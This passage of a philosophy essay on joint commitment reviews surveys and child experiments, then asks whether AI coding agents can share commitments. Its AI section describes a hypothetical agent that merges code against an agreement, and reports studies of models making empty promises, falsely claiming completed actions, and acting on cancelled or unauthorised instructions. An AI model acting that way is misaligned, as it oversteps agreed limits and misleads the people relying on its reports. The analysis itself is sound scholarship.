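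## Experiments on whether people recognise these standings

Most of the judgements so far are philosophers' own intuitions about cases. Gilbert finds it clear that Marta can rebuke José for stopping, Bratman doubts that acting together always creates such obligations, and each expects the reader to agree. Several researchers have therefore put the philosophers' examples to people with no stake in the dispute, and others have observed how young children respond when a partner abandons a shared activity.

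The results matter more to Gilbert than they would to most philosophers, because she holds that people who act together have obligations to each other and also understand that they do. If ordinary people walking together don't understand this, that part of her theory is false. Darwall has said that his theory also depends partly on psychology. His argument starts from what people take for granted when they make demands of one another, and it needs them to be able to hold themselves to a demand. The argument would have no starting point if nobody worked that way, but even if everybody does, Darwall still has to show how what people take for granted establishes that they really have the authority to make demands.

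### Two hikers who have both given up

Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, adapted Gilbert's story of the hikers Ned and Olive. They ran three preregistered online experiments. In the first, 92 people each read one of three stories. In the simple version, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way they meet Pam, and Olive tells her, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." In the test version, Olive says the same thing after she and Ned have both secretly changed their minds. In the third version, they never had a plan together. Olive set out alone, gave up on reaching the top, and met Ned by chance on the path before Pam appeared.

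Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, whether Olive's statement was accurate, whether she and Ned had a commitment to walk to the top, and whether they had an obligation to. The second experiment, with 91 people, changed Olive's sentence to the more natural "We will walk to the top of the hill." The third, with 63 people, replaced the hike with a five-set tennis match because, unlike a hiker, a tennis player can't carry on alone. This experiment had no version without a shared plan.

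| Average rating | Simple plan | Both have secretly given up | No shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, first wording: statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hike, first wording: commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hike, second wording: statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hike, second wording: commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
| Tennis: commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |
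| Tennis: obligation | 2.70 | 2.81 | – |

On Gilbert's view, neither hiker can cancel the plan alone, so people who share her view should rate the test version about the same as the simple one and well above the version with no plan. In both hiking experiments, people instead rated the test version, in which both hikers had given up on the plan, well below the simple one and close to the version with no plan. The tennis results fit Gilbert's view better, since people rated "We are playing a 5-set match" about as accurate after the secret change of mind as before it, but they still saw less commitment after the change.

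Obligation ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions in any of the experiments. Michael and Butterfill suspect that "obligation" struck people as too strong a word for a casual outing. The layout may also have contributed, because the answer scale for this question ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", while the scales for the other two ran the other way. Gilbert's theory also implies that the three ratings should correlate. In the hiking experiments, people who saw more commitment tended to find Olive's statement more accurate, but their obligation ratings predicted neither of the other two.

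Some of the printed statistics can't be right. For the first experiment, Michael and Butterfill report that people rated Olive's statement significantly lower in the test version than in the version with no plan, with a *t* value (a measure of how clearly two averages differ) of 7 and an effect size of 0.32. With about thirty people in each group, an effect of that size would give a *t* of little more than 1, which is no evidence of a difference. For the second experiment, they report a *t* of 42.06 with an effect size of 2.11, which would give a *t* of about 8. They also report a *t* of 0.23 with an effect size of 0.62, though that *t* implies an effect size of about 0.06. These errors make the claim that the test version scored lower unreliable, but the results still don't support Gilbert, because for that the test version would have to score clearly higher than the version with no plan.

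A bigger limitation is that both hikers have changed their minds. Michael and Butterfill acknowledge that Gilbert could be wrong about this case and still be right that one person can't cancel a shared plan alone, which is what matters when José stops and Marta wants to go on. Olive's statement is also misleading, since she knows she isn't going to the top, and people may have rated it lower for that reason. And "commitment" can mean determination, which two people who have given up lack.

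None of the three questions concerns the standing to demand or rebuke. Suppose Ned had turned round halfway up without saying anything, while Olive still wanted to go on. Someone could think "obligation" far too heavy a word for a Sunday walk and still think that Olive could say "Hey, we were going to the top!" Michael and Butterfill conclude that intuitions, even those of a large sample, may be a poor basis for a theory of acting together. They don't conclude that Gilbert is wrong, since people may connect these ideas without being able to say so, or the connection may hold even though people miss it.

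### Leaving without a word

In *Normativity in joint action* (2019), Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar came closer to asking about standing. They report six online surveys of American adults, who answered on scales from 0 to 6. In the first, Will's car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, or helps push for a few seconds and leaves without a word, or says "Here, let me help," pushes for many minutes and then leaves without a word. The median answer to whether Alexander should tell Will he was going was 0 when he walked past, 4 after the brief push and 3.5 after the long one. People thought he had little obligation to help in any version, so joining in seems to have given him an obligation to tell Will he was leaving.

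In the second survey, participants rated how acceptable it would be for Will to call out, "Hey, where are you going?" The results were much weaker here. The median was 1 when Alexander had walked past and 3 when he had helped briefly, and the long push made no significant difference. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar explain this by Gilbert's distinction between having a standing and being justified in using it. Will may have the standing to call out, but it would be ungrateful to reproach a stranger who has just done him a favour. This explanation is reasonable, since a question about what is "acceptable" does seem to concern justification more than standing. But it would also cover almost any low score, so it needs independent support.

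In a version without the favour, two people spot each other on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and walk together chatting until one of them leaves at 59th Street. The researchers asked whether the other has "the right to call out" the one who leaves. Ratings were higher than for two strangers who merely walked side by side, but the median rose only from 0 to 1. The difference was far larger when the researchers asked a fresh group whether the person leaving should notify the other. People apparently believe that a walker shouldn't leave without saying so, but are much less sure that the one left behind may complain about it. On Gilbert's account, the obligation to notify and the right to complain should be two descriptions of one relation.

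Another of the surveys tested the reverse inference, from how two people treat each other to whether they are together. Two men come out of a lift, and the shorter one either says nothing, or glances back so that the taller one speeds up, or says "Come on, hurry up!" People who read about the glance or the remark were more inclined to think the men were together. This is some of the best evidence for Gilbert in the set, although it doesn't use her vocabulary. When one adult tells another to hurry up, we assume they are doing something together, presumably because a stranger would have no standing to say it.

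In the last survey, two men are breaking into a cash machine when the one holding the bag suddenly walks out. Participants thought the break-in thoroughly wrong, but their median answer to whether he should tell his partner he was leaving was 5 out of 6. The median was 0 in a comparison story, where two customers grab notes from a machine that has started spraying them out. Bratman expects any obligations between partners to be ordinary moral ones, and it is hard to see why morality would require a thief to tell his partner he is leaving. However, the partner might be in more danger if he doesn't know he is alone, and concern for his safety could explain the answer. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar also point out that an obligation to give notice is much less than Gilbert needs, since on her account the man owes it to his partner to stay and hold the bag.

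### Giving notice and asking permission

Gilbert says that, special understandings aside, nobody may leave a joint activity without the others' agreement. *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2021) tested this by giving 214 people the Fifth Avenue story and asking whether the person who leaves has to seek permission. The median answer was 0 for strangers walking side by side and for the pair who chatted, and 1 for a pair who also laughed together and kept pace. It reached 3 only when the two had exchanged promises. In a second study, with 192 people, the median was 5 for having to give notice and 1 for having to seek permission.

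The order of the questions also affected the answers. People who were asked about permission first gave a median rating of 2 for how far the walkers were acting together, while every other group gave a median of 4. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that the permission question drew attention to a bond the walkers don't have, which made them look more separate.

They conclude that people need to give notice to stop acting together, but need permission only to get out of a promise. If so, this is a problem for Gilbert, who explains both as joint commitments, because the same idea can't straightforwardly explain why notice is enough in one case but not in the other. The result fits better with Roth's view that Gilbert's rule about leaving is too strict.

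Gilbert has a good reply, though. In her own example of people who may leave when they like, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and arranges to stroll with him for as long as it suits them both. The people in the survey also run into each other on Fifth Avenue, so a reader could easily assume they have the same understanding. In the 2021 version, the chatting pair also scored only 2.5 out of 6 for acting together, so many readers may not have seen a joint activity there. A walk with an agreed destination, like Marta and José's walk to the bank, would be a fairer test. Asking permission can also be so casual that it is hard to tell from giving notice. Someone who says "I'd better go, OK?" and waits for a nod has arguably done both.

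The philosopher Guido Löhr noticed that the surveys asked whether the walker *should* give notice but whether he *has to* seek permission. Many people think they should vote in a local election without thinking that they have to, so the permission question may have been harder to agree with. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, asked 101 new people the permission question with "should" in place of "have to". The median stayed close to 0 for the chatting pair and rose from 3 to 4 for the pair who had promised, but the rise wasn't statistically significant.

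This deals with most of the worry. It would have been better to ask about notice with "have to" as well, since Löhr's point could also mean that the earlier surveys overstated the obligation to notify.

Löhr also doubts that an obligation is much of an obligation if we can end it just by announcing that we are leaving. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar have the stronger argument here, since a tenant who must give a month's notice is free to go but still wrongs her landlord if she leaves without giving it. Löhr's suggestion that people were only reporting good manners is harder to dismiss. Leaving a dinner party without saying goodbye is rude, but a host who minds may not think that anyone has broken an obligation. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar answer that Bratman is still wrong if acting together always brings such norms with it and these norms create obligations between the people involved. That is true,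 but manners would be a disappointing basis for the authority Gilbert has in mind.

### Children whose partners walk out

Psychologists can create a joint commitment with young children, break it and watch how the children react, rather than survey people about an imaginary walker. *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment* (Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello, 2019) describes several such experiments and reports a new one.

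In an experiment that Gräfenhain and colleagues published in 2009, an adult either said "Let's play" and waited for the child's "Okay", or simply joined in with what the child was doing. The adult then stopped playing. Three-year-olds who had agreed to play waited longer and tried harder to get the adult to start again than those who hadn't. The agreement made no difference with two-year-olds. In a second experiment, another adult offered the child a more exciting game. Two-year-olds simply left. Three-year-olds who had agreed to play often hesitated, looked at the first adult, handed over the tool they had been using or apologised. They did so much more often than three-year-olds who had made no agreement.

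Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2018), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, studied 144 three-year-olds in pairs. Each pair agreed to play a game, which then broke down in one of three ways. If the partner seemed to be refusing to play her part, the other child protested, often heatedly (for example, "No, you can't do it like that!"), and later told on her. If the partner didn't know how the game worked, the other child tended to teach her. If the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus. The game was spoiled in much the same way each time, so disappointment alone doesn't explain the protests. Three-year-olds seem to draw the same distinction Strawson drew between an injury done in ignorance and one done with ill will.

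The 2019 experiment examined how a commitment ends. Each of 144 children, half aged three and half aged five, agreed with a puppet to collect beads for bracelets, sealing the agreement with an "Okay" and a high five. Most of the beads were in containers that needed two players. The puppet left just when the child had pushed one of these containers up and was waiting. It either left without a word, said it had forgotten something and had to go, or gave that same reason and asked whether that was all right.

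| How the puppet left | Child protested (age 3 / age 5) | Child wanted it scolded (age 3 / age 5) | Child said it deserved a bracelet (age 3 / age 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a word | 83% / 42% | 50% / 75% | 67% / 46% |
| After giving notice | 38% / 17% | 67% / 58% | 75% / 50% |
| With the child's permission | 8% / 8% | 25% / 17% | 92% / 79% |

The children's immediate reactions depended a good deal on whether the puppet gave notice. When they later decided whether the puppet should be scolded, notice made almost no difference and only permission mattered. This is closer to Gilbert's view than anything in the adult surveys. The two sets of results may still be compatible, because the children had made an explicit agreement and the walkers on Fifth Avenue had not. The adults also thought that permission mattered more once the walkers had promised.

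The figures for permission make Gilbert's view look slightly better supported than it is. The puppet could leave with permission only if the child gave it, and the researchers dropped six children who didn't, who were the most likely to have objected. Counting all six as protesters would raise the protest rate from 8 per cent to about 19. That is still far below the 63 per cent of children who protested when the puppet left without a word, but closer to the 27 per cent who protested after notice.

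Kachel and colleagues think five-year-olds protested less because they assumed the puppet had a good reason to leave. But three-quarters of the five-year-olds wanted it scolded after it left silently, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Perhaps the older children were just more reluctant to confront it directly. Only two of the protests used normative language (about rules or obligations), and "But I can't do it alone" may express frustration as much as a claim. An adult had set up the agreement, so some children may have objected because the puppet was disobeying her. But she hadn't given it permission to leave in any of the three versions, so disobedience poorly explains the differences between them.

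Warneken, Chen and Tomasello reported in 2006 that when an adult broke off a shared task or game, every child in their study tried at least once to bring him back by communicating with him, while none of their three young chimpanzees did. The children may have wanted the adult back without thinking that he owed it to them to return. They were between 18 and 24 months old, and Kachel and colleagues find no reliable signs that children under about three regard collaboration as binding. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the wish to do things together than about any standing to demand it.

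### Tomasello's synthesis

Michael Tomasello, who worked on all of these experiments with children, draws on both Gilbert and Darwall in his account of the origins of morality. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) he argues that early humans came to depend on partners to get food. Partners could see that they might swap roles, and that each role had the same requirements whoever played it. They came to regard each other as equals who deserved respect, and they made joint commitments to reduce the risk that one of them would desert. He calls the result a second-personal morality. Group-wide norms came later, as people began to live in larger cultural groups.

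Kachel and colleagues describe people who make a joint commitment as staking their reputations. Each partner in effect declares in advance that if he fails to cooperate, the other may legitimately protest, and that he would accept the protest as warranted. They take the idea of joint commitment from Gilbert and that of mutual respect from Darwall. Darwall himself objects that partners would already need authority over each other before they could commit themselves.

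Gilbert thinks Tomasello puts too much into the commitment. He writes that it is essential to a joint commitment that "we" agree to sanction together whichever of us doesn't conform. Gilbert replies that the parties may understand only that they should use their standing to rebuke insofar as a rebuke would help bring about future conformity. On her account, the commitment itself gives them that standing, without a further agreement to punish anyone. She also avoids the common phrase "committed *to one another*", which she finds unclear, and says instead that the parties are committed by and with one another. And she shares the philosopher Kyle Stanford's doubt that Tomasello is justified in using moral notions such as desert and respect to explain how all this began.

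The bead experiment bears on the last point but doesn't settle it. Children were less likely to say that the puppet *deserved* a bracelet if it had left without permission, which sounds like a moral judgement. Yet when they divided the beads themselves, the way the puppet had left made no significant difference to how many they gave it. If respect and fair shares both came with the commitment, as Tomasello's account suggests, the children should also have given fewer beads to a puppet that left without permission.

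Another reply to Tomasello is that people can feel committed when nobody is in a position to demand anything. John Michael, Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich defend a minimal account in which the sense of commitment doesn't require an agreement. In experiments they published in 2016, participants watched videos of pairs working on a task and judged how long each pair would resist a tempting alternative. Participants expected more persistence from pairs whose actions were closely coordinated. According to Michael and Butterfill, perceived commitment and perceived obligation diverged in these experiments.

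If a stranger at the gym has been matching your pace on the next rowing machine for twenty minutes, you may feel awkward about stopping, even though he would never object. Tomasello can answer that an explicit "Okay" changed what three-year-olds did, so agreement adds something to this feeling. But because the feeling can arise without agreement, it is risky to treat every sign of loyalty to a partner as a sign that someone recognises the partner's standing. A child who waits for the puppet to come back could be loyal or just hopeful. Protesting when the puppet leaves is better evidence that the child recognises such standing, and apologising before leaving the puppet is better still.

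### Feeling obliged and being obliged

People can feel obligations they don't have. A gentleman who ignored a challenge to a duel may have been deeply ashamed, and a peasant who failed to bow to his lord may have felt guilty. The children in the bead experiment protested to a puppet, which couldn't owe them anything. They may have been treating it as a person within a game, but their protests show how they regarded their partner, not what the partner owed. An obligation also doesn't depend on being felt, since Daniel would still owe Ruth two hundred pounds if he had forgotten the loan.

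Feelings count for a little more on Gilbert's account than this suggests, because people's attitudes are part of what makes a joint commitment. A psychologist can gather evidence that two children meet Gilbert's conditions for a joint commitment, but can't observe whether it gives either child the authority to hold the other to it. Even if everyone agreed that Anna may call Marco to order, their agreement wouldn't explain why she may.

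The surveys can hurt Gilbert's case more than they can help it. She relies heavily on what Marta says to José sounding natural, so she loses some support if most people don't find it natural. Michael and Butterfill point out that she could give up the claim that the parties always understand their obligations, and Roth's objection about young children already gives her a reason to do so. But then she would need another way to show that the obligations exist.

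Three-year-olds can tell an unwilling partner from one who is unable to take part, and they object to the unwilling one. Some of them apologise before leaving a game themselves. For Darwall, this behaviour is evidence about competence, because it looks like an early form of the abilities that he thinks give people authority over one another. But the feudal lord could accept all these findings and still deny that his peasants have any claims on him.

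These experiments also don't test the difference between Marta and a bystander, on which Gilbert's argument depends. In the surveys, the only person who might call out is the one left behind. In the bead experiment, the children decided whether the experimenter should scold the puppet, and many were happy for her to do it, although she hadn't been a party to the agreement. An experiment could easily have Will, a friend sitting in his car and a stranger across the road each shout "Hey, where are you going?" at Alexander, and ask people which of them he has to answer. Gilbert would expect people to single out Will. Darwall would too, but he would also expect them to think it fitting for the stranger to blame Alexander if Alexander had done anything wrong.

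## Whether an AI system could be a party to a joint commitment

Gilbert doesn't require the parties to a joint commitment to be human. After telling the story of Dee's table-carrying creatures, she allows that beings might regularly make such commitments because someone manufactured them to, or because they evolved that way. We can't stipulate that a real AI system has the power to make joint commitments, as we can with her imaginary creatures.

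Suppose Helen, a programmer, is working on a payroll program with a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. Helen writes, "Let's not merge anything until the tests pass." To merge a change is to add it to the shared version of the program, and the tests are small programs that check whether everything still works. The agent replies, "Agreed, neither of us merges until they pass." That afternoon, with two tests still failing, the agent merges a change. Helen writes, "We agreed to wait. Why did you merge that?" The agent apologises and removes the change. The next morning Helen, in a hurry, merges a change of her own while a test is failing and says nothing about it. The agent posts a message, "We agreed not to merge until the tests pass, and one is failing."

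If Helen's partner were a human colleague, Gilbert would say that each of them had the standing to complain. On a more deflating view, Helen and the agent never had an agreement. She decided how to work and set up a tool accordingly. Her reproach was like swearing at a printer, and the agent's message was in effect a reminder from herself. Which view is right depends on whether the agent meets Gilbert's conditions.

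### Expressing readiness

The agent's "Agreed" looks like an expression of readiness. In its reply, the agent restated Helen's proposal correctly and applied it to both of them. Isobel's friends did less when they exchanged pleased glances about going to London.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that such words can't express anything of the kind. Its premises are that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds is a matter of understanding causes, and that a speaker who can't understand other minds can't perform speech acts such as promising. The first premise is hard to accept for a coding agent, which finds out why a test fails by changing a line, running the test again and seeing what happens. People also learn about causes this way. Someone could still doubt that skill with programs carries over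 to minds.

A party must also *be* ready, and there is some evidence on this point. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that an agent's tools and set-up gave it no way to keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. They gave language models 293 requests that invite such promises. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, four fairly small ones made an empty promise, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 45.9 per cent of their responses, compared with 4.4 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model. Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do cut their failures nearly in half.

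A man who promises to come to dinner on a day when he knows he will be at sea isn't ready to come, and a model that can't predict whether it will be running tomorrow seems no better placed. The stronger model mostly avoids this problem, and Helen's agent avoids it entirely, since it only had to refrain from merging. But an agent can be able to keep a promise without being ready to make it. Developers train models to be agreeable, and agreement produced by that training may not count as consent. This doubt matters less for Gilbert than for most philosophers, because Gilbert counts the commitments of Dee's creatures even though Dee decides what they will commit themselves to.

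### Common knowledge

Helen and the agent have their agreement in writing, and either can quote it. But *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for what AI agents do, holds that current systems can't share genuine common knowledge with anyone, and calls people's dealings with them a "functional illusion" of shared activity. In support, it cites a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which long predates today's language models, so the claim is little more than an assertion.

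*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh 1999), an early paper on how software agents can bind themselves to each other, contains a better argument. Computers can't produce the endless series of "I know that you know" by exchanging messages unless their designers make strong simplifying assumptions. Each message might get lost, so the sender needs a confirmation, which might also get lost. But Helen would be in the same position if she arranged something with a human colleague by email. People can make joint commitments by email, so Gilbert's condition must be looser than the endless series suggests. On the looser reading, an agent that can see the exchange, and can see that Helen has seen it, seems to qualify.

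The condition matters more when there are three parties. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, imagine Alex inviting Baldo and Carla to a party. If each pair agrees in a separate conversation, there are three pairwise commitments but none that all three share. Similarly, if Helen makes the plan with the agent and then separately with her colleague Omar, the agent and Omar have not agreed to anything with each other, so neither could rebuke the other for merging early.

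### A will that can be committed

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models have the right kind of will. Keshet argues that a morally responsible agent must be able to bear commitments, have thoughts that are about things in their own right, and regard its actions as its own. A language model turns inputs into outputs using probabilities learned from data, and Keshet holds that this fully describes how it works.

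Being able to describe a system in terms of probabilities doesn't rule out its making decisions. Sophia decided to go to Cafe Rosso for lunch, even though a complete description of her neurons wouldn't include lunch or the cafe. Keshet's case therefore has to rest on the claim that a model's apparent thoughts are about things only because people interpret them that way, and it is hard to say what observation would support or weaken that claim.

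Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes testable conditions for AI accountability. On this view, an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. It has such a commitment if and only if it can reflect on how it pursues a goal and make suitable changes to keep performing as well as its resources allow. Some coding agents behave roughly like this when an approach fails and they try another. The proposal's weakness is that a system could be very good at adjusting how it pursues a goal without treating the goal as something it *ought* to pursue.

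Keshet and Fleig-Goldstein are both concerned with responsibility, but Gilbert requires less. A being need only be able to make a decision and then be mistaken to ignore it, as Sophia was. A coding agent may write a plan ("run the tests, then merge"), skip the first step, notice, and go back, which resembles Sophia's case. A washing machine that resumes its programme after a power cut also resembles it somewhat, but nobody thinks the machine has corrected a mistake of its own. The agent is more like Sophia than the washing machine is, because it can reconsider the plan and state what it did wrong. Whether it is enough like her is the least settled question about the four conditions.

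Looking inside a model can't directly settle whether it could be a party to a joint commitment. As Salice and Massin (2025) point out in *So Close and Yet So Far*, a commitment in Gilbert's sense is a fact about what one has reason to do, not a psychological state. An engineer who finds only numbers in a model therefore hasn't shown that it has no commitments, just as a surgeon who finds only tissue in a person's brain hasn't shown that the person has none. The engineer might still find evidence about the process that produces commitments.

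### Acting in the light of the commitment

Agents can coordinate smoothly without meeting this condition. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that worked on their own assigned tasks and succeeded jointly only through a memory store that nobody had presented to them as shared. Only some of the nine models tested habitually left work where others could find it. The paper notes that its measure doesn't require the agents to have intended to coordinate. The agents were more like hikers following a path that others have worn than like Ned and Olive.

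*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to Helen's case. In a scripted workplace chat, an employee, Alice, asks an AI assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as deploying a service after the tests pass, and the assistant promises to do it. Later someone calls off the task. This may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The paper, which cites both Gilbert and Darwall, counts only Alice, her delegate and anyone the operator's policy authorises as having the standing to release the assistant from its promise. The researchers ran six models through 1,440 such episodes, setting some aside for development.

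Two of the models went wrong in opposite ways. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after Alice had cancelled it, typically acknowledging her message and then going ahead a few turns later. GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but without a policy it dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then wrote "go ahead after all", five of the six models went ahead in at least two-thirds of runs.

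Instructions helped the stronger models a great deal. When a short policy explained who could cancel a request, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never dropped a promise on the word of someone without standing unless it had checked with Alice first. Learning this from a policy doesn't disqualify the model, because people are also taught who may release them from a promise, and what matters is whether they then act on it. The results without the policy are more worrying, because a party that loses track of whom it owes whenever a third person speaks up isn't acting in light of the commitment.

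Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model understands *joint* commitments. Wei and colleagues treat a promise as something its recipient can cancel alone, but normally nobody can end a joint commitment alone. Alice has also promised nothing in the experiment, so the assistant never has occasion to object to anything she does.

### Who would the party be?

When Helen says "you" to the agent, she could be referring to several things. One is the model itself, the trained network that serves many users at once, but it is a poor candidate for a party to her agreement. The agreement changes nothing in the network unless the developer trains it further, and another user may be telling the same model to merge everything immediately. The findings of Tang and colleagues also count against it, because whether a promise is empty depends on the tools and memory around the model.

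The particular run of the model that wrote "Agreed" is a better candidate, but it may not last. Suppose it ended when Helen went home, and a new run that had read its notes sent her the message she got the next morning. If only the first run was a party, the second has no more standing than the bystander who sees José stop, even though it has read the notes.

A system that includes the notes, the tools and whichever run is using them avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues found that keeping a written record changed what a system did. When the models kept a ledger of their promises, Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises it no longer owed in 6 per cent of runs instead of 67 per cent. The ledger also made mistakes last longer, since without the policy every model recorded cancellations by people who had no standing to make them. A party can remain the same while its parts change. Singh gives groups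 names so that, like a committee, they can keep the same identity and commitments while members come and go.

This candidate also has problems. If Helen copies the notes into a second system, it is unclear whether she has one partner or two. She could also delete the notes, and the agent would never object to anything again. Gilbert shouldn't count that as ending the commitment, just as Marta couldn't end hers by giving José a drug that made him forget the bank.

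Many philosophers think the party to the commitment is the company behind the system. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes Philip Nickel, who finds it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who think such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you the chocolate. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in your home. You tell it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. The device isn't defective, because Amazon warned in the manual that it would make mistakes while it learned, and Amazon had no control over what it did. Löhr concludes that Amazon hasn't broken a promise to you, and that either we extend our notion of responsibility to the chatbot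 or it never really promised anything.

Löhr's argument shows that the company doesn't automatically owe whatever its chatbot says it will do, but not that the chatbot owes it. Löhr himself finds it hard to see how a machine could. He is also too quick to excuse the company for lacking control, since a hotel can promise its guests a quiet night without controlling the street outside. A better reason to excuse the company in Helen's case is that it had no part in the agreement, since nobody there knows that she and the agent made a plan.

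Gilbert's non-basic case, in which Jane let Tom decide for both of them, could supply the missing part. A company could likewise tell its customers openly that it will honor whatever its agent agrees with them. Helen would then have a partner that can pay compensation and, if companies can be moral agents, perhaps answer for itself. But the company would also be the one with standing to make demands of her and rebuke her, and it would be odd if a software firm could reproach her for merging her own payroll program too soon.

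### Debtors and creditors in software

Computer scientists have represented directed obligations between software agents for decades without waiting for answers to these questions. In the notation of Singh, C(x, y, G, p) means that x, the *debtor*, is committed to y, the *creditor*, to bring about the condition p. G is the group in which they make the commitment, whose norms apply to it and which settles disputes about it. Agents can perform six operations:

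- *Create* sets up the commitment.
- *Discharge* fulfils it, by bringing about p.
- *Cancel* lets the debtor withdraw, if the group's policies allow it.
- *Release* lets the creditor, or the group, excuse the debtor.
- *Delegate* passes the commitment to a new debtor.
- *Assign* passes the benefit of it to a new creditor.

Helen's agreement with the agent takes two commitments, with the project team as the group:

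- *c1* = C(agent, Helen, team, the agent merges nothing while a test is failing)
- *c2* = C(Helen, agent, team, Helen merges nothing while a test is failing)

| What happens | Effect on *c1* | Effect on *c2* |
|---|---|---|
| Helen and the agent agree | Create | Create |
| The agent merges early | Violation | None |
| Helen rebukes the agent, which apologises | None | None |
| Helen merges early without a word | Release, if her silence counts as one | Cancel, if team policy allows it; otherwise violation |
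| The agent objects | None | None |

The condition needs careful wording, because an obvious way of writing Helen's plan would count the agent's early merge as a success. *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides by Singh (2019), gives a later version in which a commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). Helen's plan could then be written as C(agent, Helen, the tests pass, the change is in the shared version). When the tests pass, the commitment *detaches*, which means that the agent now owes the merge unconditionally. But in the life cycle summarised in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a commitment is satisfied once its consequent comes true, and the early merge would make it true.

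The table has no entry for the rebuke or the objection, although Helen and the agent would think them important. The notation does cover the standing to make them, since Singh follows Hohfeld in treating what the creditor can demand and what the debtor owes as one relation. But demanding and rebuking aren't among the six operations. Singh reports that Cristiano Castelfranchi, another pioneer of the field, required a debtor who cancels to be committed to not opposing the creditor's complaints. Singh leaves that to each group's policy, because some societies expect defaulters to accept complaints meekly and others don't.

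The notation also leaves out that the plan is joint. Helen's agreement becomes two separate commitments, and either debtor may be able to cancel one without affecting the other. Singh's "collective commitment" doesn't fix this, because it consists of each member's own commitment to the group. It is also stricter than Gilbert's joint commitment in one way. The members can give it up only if they mutually believe that the goal is impossible, so Helen and the agent couldn't drop the plan simply by agreeing to.

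Finally, Singh's account deliberately leaves out what the parties think. If a professor posts a letter offering a student a job, the professor is committed at once, even if the letter never arrives. This suits engineers because they can check what was recorded but not what a party thinks. A system can therefore have any number of commitments in Singh's sense without meeting any of Gilbert's psychological conditions. Designers still find such records useful for teams of AI agents. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that delegates work creates a record of the intended outcome, the stage the work has reached and what each side is responsible for. These records are linked, which lets the team coordinate without any agent having to see the whole plan.

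Other formal approaches differ on these points. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses Promise Theory, in which a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody. Helen could observe that the agent hadn't done what it said, but she couldn't complain that it owed her anything. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana instead give the group its own operator. In their logic, two agents can be jointly committed to something that neither is individually committed to, which fits Marta and José. But they count a group as jointly committed to something only if its members have arranged their choices so that it comes about, which means that nobody can break a joint commitment. If the agent merged early, it and Helen would turn out never to have had one, and she would have nothing to rebuke it for.

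### A robot that waits for its visitor

Researchers who build robots have paid more attention to what happens when a partner fails. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) used the example of Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005. Rackham's software represented commitments at the start of a tour but hardly used them during the rest of it. The researchers proposed a framework for managing commitments throughout.

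One proposal for a robot guide starts from two expectations, that the visitor will follow and that the robot will adapt its speed to the visitor's. These expectations are *normative*, meaning that people react to a failure with blame or a request for reasons, not just surprise. The robot should make clear what it expects ("please follow me") and check that the visitor is following. If the visitor wanders off, it should stop, look back and wait, then go over and ask whether everything is all right. The robot should also show that it is doing its own part. If it goes too fast, it should recognise a shout of "Wait for me!", apologise and slow down.

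The researchers had not yet implemented this framework, so it is only a design. It covers much of what Singh's operations omit, since either the robot or the visitor can complain or apologize. It is less clear that the robot would be rebuking anyone, because it stops and looks back to get the visitor moving again, and a sheepdog does something similar with sheep. Fernandez Castro and colleagues write that the robot's response would make the visitor aware of "his obligations to the robot". The visitor would have such obligations only if the robot were a party to the tour, which takes more than behaving like one.

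### The agent's side of the bargain

If the robot or the coding agent is a party to a joint commitment, then on Gilbert's account it has the standing to demand and rebuke as well as obligations. Helen can call the agent to order because she is a co-author of the plan that binds them both. The agent is then a co-author too, so it can call Helen to order for the same reason. She may find the agent's message the next morning impertinent, but if she dismisses it because the agent has no standing, she can't also maintain that the agent owed it to her to wait for the tests.

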